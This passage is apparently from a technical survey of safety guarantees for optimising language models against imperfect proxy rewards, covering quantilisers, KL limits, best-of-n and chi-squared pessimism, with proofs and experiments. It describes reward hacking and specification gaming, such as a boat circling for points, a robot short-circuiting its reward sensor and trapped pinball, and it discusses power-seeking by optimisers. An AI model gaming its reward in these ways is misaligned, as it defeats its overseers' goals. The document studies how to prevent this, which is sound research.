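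Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

The inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody needs to know the true one. If c(a) is the probability that action a causes a catastrophe, and actions drawn from the trusted distribution have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, then actions chosen by a quantiliser with q = 0.01 have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

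The 2e guarantee holds for any optimiser, but only if the proxy is nearly right about every answer. Taylor's guarantee allows the proxy to be very wrong about some answers, provided that the average cost under the trusted distribution is small, but it covers only an optimiser that stays within the cap of 1/q. Both guarantees hold even if the errors fall in the worst possible places.

A simple sampling procedure stays within the same cap. If the system draws 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution and picks one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy reward, no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Best-of-n keeps one draw out of n, so it has the same cost guarantee as a quantiliser with q = 1/n. The exact quantiliser gets slightly more proxy reward under the same cap, which is why top-10% sampling beat best-of-10 in the thousand-answer example.

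### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilising is optimal for a designer who knows very little about the errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends the theorem. In its basic form, the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under the trusted distribution.

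Let t be the largest factor by which another rule multiplies any action's probability. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action with that factor, so the rule's expected cost is t × k. A quantiliser with q = 1/t has the same worst-case expected cost. It also has at least as much expected proxy reward, because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as a cap of t allows. So for every rule, some quantiliser guarantees at least as much true reward.

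A quantiliser keeps the very top of the ranking, even though a proxy is most likely to be wrong there, because the theorem assumes no knowledge of where the errors are. Under that assumption, skipping the top 1 per cent and sampling from the next 10 per cent would lower proxy reward without lowering the worst-case harm. If the designer does know that errors cluster at the top, skipping it can be better, but then the theorem no longer applies.

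Any rule that might choose an action outside the trusted distribution has an unlimited worst case. Carey shows that some familiar compromises have nearly the same problem, such as scoring each action by a weighted sum of its proxy reward and its similarity to human behaviour, then taking the best. When there are very many actions, each has a tiny probability under the trusted distribution, so always choosing one of them multiplies its probability enormously. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, considers the optimality theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, since RLHF already does that with its KL penalty.

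### Choosing q

If the designers know k, they can keep expected harm within a chosen limit by setting q to at least k divided by that limit. In the thousand-answer example, k is 0.0111, so a designer who would accept an expected harm of 0.05 should use a q of about 0.22.

The designer can also choose the q with the highest guaranteed true reward, which is the quantiliser's proxy reward minus k/q.

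| q | Proxy reward | Cap on expected cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 11.1 | −10 |

The best q is about 0.15. The true reward equals the guarantee in every row because the one bad answer also has the highest proxy score.

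Estimating k is difficult because rare, very harmful failures can account for most of it, and a test of ordinary size will usually miss them. Even if 1,000 draws from the trusted distribution turn up no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If each failure did as much harm as the bad answer, 11.1, k could be as high as 0.033, three times its real value. The designers would also need to know how bad a failure could be, which they can't learn from draws that contain no failures.

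### A larger target

Softer optimisation makes more proxies acceptable. Suppose we add more bad answers to the thousand, each with a true reward of −10 and ranked at the top by the proxy. A maximiser fails if there is even one bad answer. Sampling from the top 10 per cent does better than the reference policy with up to four bad answers, and sampling from the top half does better with up to 23.

It also makes ordinary testing more useful, because a quantiliser's average error is at most 1/q times the average error a developer measures on fresh draws from the trusted distribution.

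For the same reason, the proxy may not need to represent everything people value. Suppose a system has to plan a laboratory experiment, and the trusted distribution consists of plans that competent scientists would write. The proxy then has to distinguish good plans from mediocre ones. It doesn't need to give the right score to a plan that takes over a city's power supply, as long as scientists almost never write one. This is an advantage over requiring the objective to be safe under any optimiser, although much of the safety then depends on the distribution instead of the objective.

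### When the proxy underrates actions

Taylor's guarantee assumes that costs are never negative. Carey considers the case where the proxy can also miss benefits, and the designer knows only that the net of hidden gains and losses averages at least −k under the trusted distribution.

Large gains can now cancel out large losses in the average. If half of all actions turn out one point better than the proxy predicts and the other half one point worse, the average error is zero, so k is zero. But if the proxy ranks the overrated half higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses one point. Carey proves that if the proxy underrates no action by more than c, the quantiliser's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + c × (1 − q)/q, which equals one point in this case.

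If hidden gains have no limit but hidden losses do, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, depending on how large the losses could be, and never from quantilising. If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because any other rule takes some action more often than the trusted distribution does and another less often, and there could be an enormous loss on the first and a balancing gain on the second.

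This matters because ordinary human actions may have large unforeseen effects in both directions. MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of quantilisers. A designer could prevent gains from cancelling losses by measuring only losses, but if ordinary actions often do great harm, k is large and the guarantee is weak.

In the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey judges that a fully general, autonomous task probably has no limit on either side, which leaves only imitation. For narrower tasks, Carey thinks quantilising makes sense under certain conditions. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and everything important must appear in either the proxy or the demonstrations. The system must not make large hidden benefits rarer, and the proxy must offer enough gain to justify departing from imitation. Carey leaves open whether any important task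 meets these conditions.

### Quantilising with a corrupted reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that observes the wrong reward in some states of its environment. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

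Their simplest quantiliser explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that high rewards are plentiful: at least half the states have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Let f be the fraction of states with a corrupt reward and h the threshold. At least a fraction 1 − h of all states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − h). The system's true reward is therefore at least h × (1 − f/(1 − h)). The best threshold is 1 − √f, which gives a regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that regret can be close to 1 both for a system that maximises observed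 reward and for one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

Randomness helps here because a maximiser seeks out the states with the highest readings, which are often the corrupt ones. Randomness would make no difference if the corrupt states were scattered at random. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, a system learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a quantiliser could probably have accepted the lower score and chosen among many ways of winning.

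They also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps for Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) and for quantilisers with three thresholds. The last column gives my calculation of the expected true reward from picking uniformly at random among the goal and corrupt tiles.

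| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did far better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because each run depended on which tile the system picked. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should select the same tiles. But with one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did much worse than an even pick would, so the experiment did not fully match the theory. The regret bound does not cover this grid anyway, because most of the tiles have low rewards.

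In most environments a system can't earn reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling directly from the policies with the highest observed reward, because a thousand of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general version makes sure the candidate policies get their reward from different states, but it has a weaker guarantee and needs too much data and computation to be practical.

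### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey's 2019 paper tests quantilisers that learn from recordings of people playing. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Carey then compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning system that maximised the proxy.

In the first game, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In the third, video pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

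The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilisers got more true reward than the maximisers in each game. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong.

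Pinball is the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its reward is never positive. But training on higher-scoring pinball recordings didn't reliably raise even the proxy score, which suggests a problem with the imitation rather than the theorem. Too little data may have been part of the problem, since the top 1 per cent is 38 recordings for the hopping robot but only about four for pinball.

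### A few bits of choice

A quantiliser with a very small q is still a powerful optimiser. By one argument, it is about as capable as a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, so anyone who distrusts that maximiser should also distrust the quantiliser.

In a long list of random draws from the trusted distribution, about one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction when q = 1/1,024, so roughly ten bits are enough to point to one. A maximiser that can only name a position on the list, using about ten bits, can therefore do about as well as the quantiliser. Conversely, ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 strategies. If the trusted distribution gives each a reasonable share of its probability, a quantiliser with a slightly smaller q will find one as good as the best.

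The quantiliser and the maximiser are equally capable but not necessarily equally safe, because the protection comes from the trusted distribution, not from the small output. Suppose a disastrous strategy has a one-in-a-trillion chance under that distribution. The quantiliser chooses it at most about once in a billion times. So does a maximiser that picks from 1,024 fresh random draws from the distribution, because the strategy is very unlikely to be among them. But if the maximiser's ten bits select from 1,024 strategies that came from somewhere else, one of them may be disastrous, and the maximiser may choose it every time.

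### Whether quantilisers seek power

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a decision rule retargetable if changing its objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that such rules choose the larger set for most objectives, and staying alive or gaining resources usually leaves more outcomes open.

Their example is a Pac-Man player that can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Every objective that ranks death highest can be turned into two that favour survival, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's. An appendix extends the result to quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

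Sampling from the top therefore does not remove the tendency to seek power. But the theorem gives a count of objectives, which does not measure danger, and it applies even to a player that picks its outcome entirely at random. It also assumes a uniform distribution, not a trusted one. If seizing control of resources is rare in the trusted distribution, the cap of 1/q keeps it rare whatever the objective. If people doing the same task often gather money and influence, though, a quantiliser may well do so more often.

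One objection is that a system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to do the work, since maximising is an effective way to get good results. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is unlikely to do this if delegating to a maximiser is very improbable under the trusted distribution.

### When good strategies are rare

A distribution can be safe and still contain too few good actions. Suppose that excellent strategies have a total probability g under the trusted distribution and disastrous ones a total probability d. To choose an excellent strategy most of the time, the quantiliser needs a q no larger than about 2g. Its upper bound on the probability of disaster, d/q, is then at least about d/(2g). If excellent strategies turn up once in a million draws and disasters once in a billion, this bound is at least about one in 2,000. If disasters are as common as excellent strategies,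 it is at least about one half, which is too weak to be useful.

Quantilising suits tasks where people sometimes succeed and the system only has to succeed more reliably. It is much less suited to a problem that no human has come close to solving, because a good solution might be rarer in the trusted distribution than a catastrophic accident. A very accurate model of one person can also be too narrow. If it predicts a single action with near certainty, the top tenth of its distribution consists almost entirely of that action, so the proxy has little effect on which action the system takes.

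Quantilisation also has practical difficulties. Finding an action in the top fraction q by random sampling takes about 1/q draws, which is ten for q = 0.1 but a million for q = one in a million. For a long task, designers must also decide whether to quantilise single steps or whole plans, a problem that Vanessa Kosoy takes up in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design people could build. A proponent of risk-averse AI systems, in a discussion on the website of the research organisation Forethought, likewise calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

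Carey's method of filtering demonstrations and imitating the best is easy enough to train, but the resulting network only approximates a quantiliser. The guarantee depends on exact probability ratios, including those of actions that almost never occur. If the trusted distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a billion and the network gives it one in a hundred thousand, the network exceeds the cap for any q above one in ten thousand. A test of a few thousand actions would probably not reveal this.

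## The view that the system should be held near a reference policy by a KL limit

On this view, a safety guarantee should assume that the system stays within a stated number of nats of its reference policy. A KL limit is looser than a quantiliser, which caps how much more likely any single action can become, because it restricts only the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. It is also easier to apply, since a language model already computes these probabilities and training can penalise the difference directly, as RLHF commonly does.

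Supporters argue that the proxy is most accurate on answers like those the reference policy writes, because it learned from comparisons of such answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the KL penalty is mainly meant to limit the consequences of reward-model errors by keeping the policy's answers similar to those in the training data. Staying close to the reference policy also tends to preserve its other abilities.

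### The best policy under a penalty

The exponential reweighting formula is easy to prove. Let r be the proxy reward of an answer and ref its probability under the reference policy. Define a reweighted policy W that gives the answer probability

W = ref × exp(r/b) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/b) under the reference policy, which makes the probabilities sum to one. It follows that ln(W/ref) = r/b − ln Z. For any other policy P, ln(P/ref) is the sum of ln(P/W) and ln(W/ref). Averaging over P's answers, multiplying by b and rearranging gives

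average r under P − b × KL(P, ref) = b × ln Z − b × KL(P, W).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on P, and this penalty is zero exactly when P equals W. The reweighted policy W is therefore the unique optimum.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the same identity and also shows that, if proxy rewards span a range R, no answer becomes more than exp(R/b) times as likely as under the reference policy. This bound gives the penalised policy a guarantee like a quantiliser's, but often a very weak one. In the thousand-answer example, R is 1.1, so the bound for b = 0.1 is about 60,000, although the bad answer becomes only 26 times as likely. For b = 0.5, the bound is about 9.

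### A penalty and a cap

Developers can instead cap the KL divergence from the reference policy at K nats and maximise proxy reward within that limit. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the solution has the same form as under a penalty, with b chosen to make the KL divergence exactly K. For a given proxy, penalties and caps therefore produce the same family of policies. But doubling every proxy reward leaves the capped policy unchanged, while under a penalty it has the same effect as halving b.

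*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference policy that nearly always gives a good answer, whose true and proxy rewards are both 0. Occasionally it gives a bad answer with a true reward of −1, which the proxy scores above the good one. If bad answers have a total probability of 0.001 and a proxy reward of 1, the mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.004, so the proxy looks accurate.

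With b = 0.2, the reweighted policy gives a bad answer 13 per cent of the time and is 0.5 nats from the reference. With b = 0.1, it gives a bad answer 96 per cent of the time and is 6.4 nats away. A cap of 2 nats would limit bad answers to 39 per cent. That rate is still terrible, but it would stay the same if the proxy scored bad answers 2 instead of 1. With the penalty at b = 0.2, the same change would raise the rate from 13 to 96 per cent. In practice, developers often adjust b during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into an approximate cap.

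### From one token to a lifetime

A KL limit means little unless we know whether it applies to each token, each answer or many answers together. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the KL divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers the new policy writes. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer, and to 5,000 nats over a thousand such answers. A divergence of 5 nats per answer is enough for the system to always do something that the reference policy does once in 148 answers.

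If the harm from proxy errors adds up across separate answers, a KL limit on each answer is enough. If the harm depends on how outputs combine, as when an agent carries out a long plan, the limit has to cover the whole plan. Otherwise each output can look normal even though the reference policy would hardly ever follow the whole plan.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, allows the "answer" to be an agent's complete record of actions and results. The environment responds to the policy and its reference by the same rule, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. This works only if the tools and permissions stay the same. If developers give the agent access to new files, its effects can change greatly even if the policy doesn't change.

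A KL budget is usually an average over prompts, so a budget of 2 nats could allow 200 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change from the reference policy on the others.

### The square-root bound

The main guarantee limits how much the proxy's average error can grow when the policy moves. Its proof starts from the identity above. Setting b to 1, replacing the proxy reward with any function f, and dropping the last term, which is never positive, gives

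average f under P ≤ KL(P, ref) + ln(average of exp(f) under the reference policy).

This is the entropy inequality, which comes from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan.

The guarantee also assumes that the error, meaning proxy reward minus true reward, is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which limits how often large errors occur. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every number t, the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (error − mean error)) under that policy is at most t²s²/2. A normally distributed error meets this condition with s equal to its standard deviation, and an error that always lies in an interval of width w meets it with s = w/2.

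Now let f be t × (error − mean error under the reference policy), for some positive t. If P is within K nats of the reference policy and D is the increase in mean error, the inequality becomes t × D ≤ K + t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

D ≤ K/t + t × s²/2.

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/s, and the result is

D ≤ s × √(2K).

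With s = 0.2, the mean error can rise by at most 0.4 under a budget of 2 nats and by at most 0.8 under a budget of 8 nats. The gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus this limit, so a policy 8 nats away that has gained 1.5 in proxy reward has gained at least 0.7 in true reward. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out of the gain in proxy reward.

Mroueh applies the inequality to the reward and shows that, when rewards are sub-Gaussian, no algorithm can raise the expected reward by more than a constant multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. Wahi applies it to the proxy's error, which gives a bound of w × √(K/2) when the error lies in an interval of width w.

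A larger KL budget can improve the guarantee. If proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation v, the reweighted policy at K nats gains v × √(2K) in proxy reward, so its true gain is at least (v − s) × √(2K), which grows with K whenever v is larger than s. For a true reward and an error that are independent and normal with equal variances, the bound guarantees that about 29 per cent of the proxy gain is real, while the actual share is half. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty approaches zero. However, they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of the true reward.

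The inequality also converts a penalty into a limit on KL divergence. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) shows that a policy K nats from the reference policy can beat the reference policy's penalised score by at most v × √(2K) − b × K, where v is now the sub-Gaussian scale of the proxy reward. The best policy cannot score worse than the reference policy, so its KL divergence is at most 2v²/b², which is 8 nats for v = 1 and b = 0.5.

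### Best-of-n as a KL limit

Best-of-n needs no KL penalty, because the number of draws already limits the KL divergence to ln n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is exact for a continuum of answers with no ties, and is otherwise only an upper bound. Mroueh proves the bound by writing rewards as an increasing function of a standard random variable for which the formula is exact. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and may reduce it if the function merges values, as it must when there are only finitely many answers.

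Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If n = 100 and no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most 0.00002 nats.

A guarantee needs only an upper bound. A KL limit of 2 nats allows 19 draws and a limit of 8 nats allows about 8,100, so with s = 0.2 the mean error rises by at most 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The bound from Huang and colleagues, which assumes only a small mean squared error, has a term that grows with √n, which is 90 for 8,100 draws. The corresponding factor here is 4, entirely because this bound assumes a light tail.

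Best-of-n also, in effect, reweights the reference policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares its probability ratio with that of a KL penalty. For an answer at position u in the ranking, the best-of-n ratio is n·u^(n − 1), which is also what a KL penalty with b = 1/(n − 1) would produce if the proxy reward were ln u.

A variant called soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(proxy/b). In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) bound its KL divergence by a quantity that approaches R/b as n grows. They find that this softer selection reduces overoptimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

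Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n never moves further from the reference policy than the fully reweighted policy does. In the thousand-answer example with b = 0.1, this limits the KL divergence of soft best-of-n to 1.33 nats for any n, whereas R/b is 11. They also show developers how to estimate an upper bound on that divergence from samples. For each set of n draws, the developer computes every answer's chance of being picked and subtracts the entropy of those chances from ln n. The average over many sets is at least the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, and exceeds that of the fully reweighted policy by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

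### How large a budget

The bound does not determine K. Aouad and colleagues relate K to the amount of training data in a model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation v. The entropy inequality limits the true gain to v × √(2K). A similar argument limits it to v × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt.

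Beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats, a larger KL budget cannot raise the limit on true reward, but it still gives the optimiser more room to exploit errors. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this threshold is 8.7 nats, and doubling the data raises it by only 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model in place of people. The highest true gain grew roughly as √(ln M), both for best-of-n and for reweighting, although ln M fitted the smallest proxy about as well. In their theoretical model, a comparison gives no information about answers other than the ones compared, so a reward model that generalises well might justify a larger budget.

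### What the guarantee needs

The error must have a light tail, and its standard deviation can be much smaller than s. In the thousand-answer example the standard deviation is 0.35, but the smallest valid s is about 3.0 because of the one large mistake. A policy within 1.40 nats of the reference, the distance of best-of-10, could give the bad answer 29 per cent of the time. This would raise the mean error by 3.2, within the bound of 5.0. Best-of-10 itself gives the bad answer only 1 per cent of the time, because it makes no answer more than 10 times as likely as it is under the reference. A KL limit alone does not impose this cap.

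For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh proves a bound with an extra term proportional to K. The KL argument fails when the error is truly heavy-tailed, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter divergence instead in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

Developers can try to remove rare errors before optimising, but labelling more of the reference policy's answers is an inefficient way to find them. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed in a simple case where each label corrects only its own answer. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad answers with a total probability of 0.001. Even after 71,000 labels on the reference policy's answers, strong optimisation would have a 95 per cent chance of producing a policy that gives bad answers more than a tenth of the time. Their method instead labels answers that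 would become likely after optimising some plausible correction of the proxy, and about 1,500 labels are then enough. It also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, where labelling the original model's answers did not.

The reference policy must be worth staying near, because the guarantee compares the new policy with it. If the reference policy often gives dangerous advice that the proxy correctly scores as bad, optimisation can reduce the danger, but a small KL budget may keep the reduction small. If the proxy does not penalise the dangerous advice at all, staying close to the reference policy gives no reason to expect improvement.

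Finally, the optimiser must stay within its budget, measured in the same unit as the guarantee, and limiting some other quantity does not ensure this. Wahi points out that developers who improve a system by rewriting its prompt may limit the number of edits, but a one-line instruction can change behaviour more than a long addition. To use the bound, they would have to measure how far the system's answers have moved.

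## The view that the optimiser should be matched to the known error

Developers who use a KL limit have to choose its size themselves. Some researchers would rather derive the limit from what developers know about the proxy's error. On their view, optimisation should go only as far as the evidence for the objective supports, and a safety guarantee should specify an algorithm that stops at that point.

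The idea, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed dataset. If the data contain little about an option, the system treats the option as nearly as bad as the data allow. Zhu and colleagues applied pessimism by lowering the scores of poorly represented answers, but their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Newer methods need no list of features and instead penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, at a rate that depends on the proxy's error.

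### How error grows as the policy moves

Let e be the proxy's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference policy. Developers can estimate it by collecting careful judgements of a sample of those answers. For each answer, let w be its probability under a new policy P divided by its probability under the reference policy. The mean absolute error under P is then the average of w × |error| over the reference policy's answers.

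The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applied here, it gives

mean error under P ≤ √(average of w²) × e.

Since w averages one under the reference policy, the average of w² is one plus the chi-squared divergence. It is also P's coverage coefficient C, because averaging w over P's own answers is the same as averaging w² over the reference policy's. So

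mean error under P ≤ e × √(1 + chi-squared) = e × √C.

If P picks only from answers that make up a sixteenth of the reference policy's output, C is 16 and the mean error is at most 4e. If those answers make up one part in 10,000, the mean error is at most 100e. Unlike the square-root bound for KL divergence, this inequality doesn't require the error to have a light tail, but it does require a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter.

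### What no algorithm can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove that part of this loss is unavoidable. Take any algorithm that chooses answers using the proxy and the reference policy, and any coverage C of at least 16 that some policy attains. There is then a proxy with root-mean-square error of at most e, and a true reward, for which the algorithm's regret against some policy with coverage of at most C is at least

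¼ × √(C × e²).

With e = 0.01, this loss is 0.01 for a coverage of 16 and 0.25 for a coverage of 10,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the first loss hardly matters, but the second is a quarter of the range.

A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the proxy scores every answer 0.5 and is right about all of them except one, which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 draws. That answer's true value is either 0 or 1. The root-mean-square error is 0.005 either way, and the proxy's scores don't indicate which value is correct. An algorithm that gives the answer with probability p loses (1 − p)/2 if the answer is good and p/2 if it is bad, so it loses at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, however much computation it uses.

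### Why best-of-n falls short

The regret bound for best-of-n has one term that shrinks as n grows and another that rises as e × √n. Huang and colleagues find that the best n gives regret proportional to e^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and that no choice of n can improve on this in general. The unavoidable loss is proportional to e. Reducing the proxy's error to a thousandth would therefore reduce the regret of best-of-n about a hundredfold, and that of an ideal algorithm a thousandfold.

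Because n controls both terms, developers can't improve the search without weakening the protection against answers that the proxy overrates. The best n may also differ from prompt to prompt.

Best-of-n does nearly as well as possible when the policy one hopes to match never makes any answer more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. In that case, about M × ln(R/e) draws are enough to match the ideal rate up to a logarithmic factor, where R is the range of rewards. The difference matters when M is much larger than C, which can happen when a policy makes a few answers far more likely and most others only slightly more likely.

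### A penalty that grows faster than the error

Suppose instead that the system maximises average proxy reward minus b/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by

max(0, (proxy reward − t)/b),

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of an answer rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

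This policy has a guarantee much like the 2e bound. Let B be any policy one would like to match, with coverage C, and let P be the solution, with coverage C′. The regret is again at most the error on B, plus B's advantage in proxy reward, plus the error on P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the two errors are at most e√C and e√C′. Because P is the best policy under the penalty, B's advantage in proxy reward is at most (b/2) × (C − C′). The regret is therefore at most

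e√C + (b/2) × C + [e√C′ − (b/2) × C′].

The part in brackets is never more than e²/(2b), however large C′ is. P's error can grow as P moves further away, but the penalty eventually grows faster. With b = e/√C, the three terms add up to 2e√C.

This bound is eight times the loss that no algorithm can avoid. With e = 0.01, it is 0.08 for a coverage of 16 and 2 for a coverage of 10,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a bound of 2 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

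Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method called InferenceTimePessimism, which needs no training. It draws a batch of answers from the reference policy, scores them, and sets t so that their weights average one. It then goes through a second batch in order, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy. The method needs about R/b draws, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the same procedure with a KL penalty could need about exp(R/b). Extra draws only bring the sampler closer to the intended distribution, so they do not weaken the guarantee.

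In the thousand-answer example, this penalty with b = 0.04 gets the same proxy reward as exponential reweighting with b = 0.1, about 0.91. It gives the bad answer 1.0 per cent of the time instead of 2.6 per cent, and its true reward is 0.80 instead of 0.61.

Huang and colleagues compared the sampler with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The reference policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and the true reward was whether the answer was correct. Each cell of the table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference policy, first for the sampler and then for best-of-8,192.

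| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The sampler did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues used the best b for each case but kept n fixed at a very large value. They suspect the gaps are small because each answer is either right or wrong. The best policy then chooses evenly among correct answers, so M equals C, and in theory a well-chosen n should do nearly as well.

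Which algorithm is optimal also depends on how one scores the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a suitably pessimistic selection rule strictly beats best-of-n in a simplified model with normally distributed answers and linear rewards. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures regret by win rate, which is how often one policy's answers beat another's, and finds that a chi-squared penalty can do much worse than the paper's own algorithm.

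### Training with the same penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build the chi-squared penalty into training. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, b × ln w equals each answer's reward, up to a constant. DPO therefore uses b × ln w as the score in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the judges' choices.

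Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces ln w with w + ln w and clips extreme differences. This small change is equivalent to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy makes no answer more than 1 + R/b times as likely as it was before optimisation. For R = 1 and b = 0.05, this limit is 21 times, compared with exp(20), or about 485 million, under a KL penalty alone.

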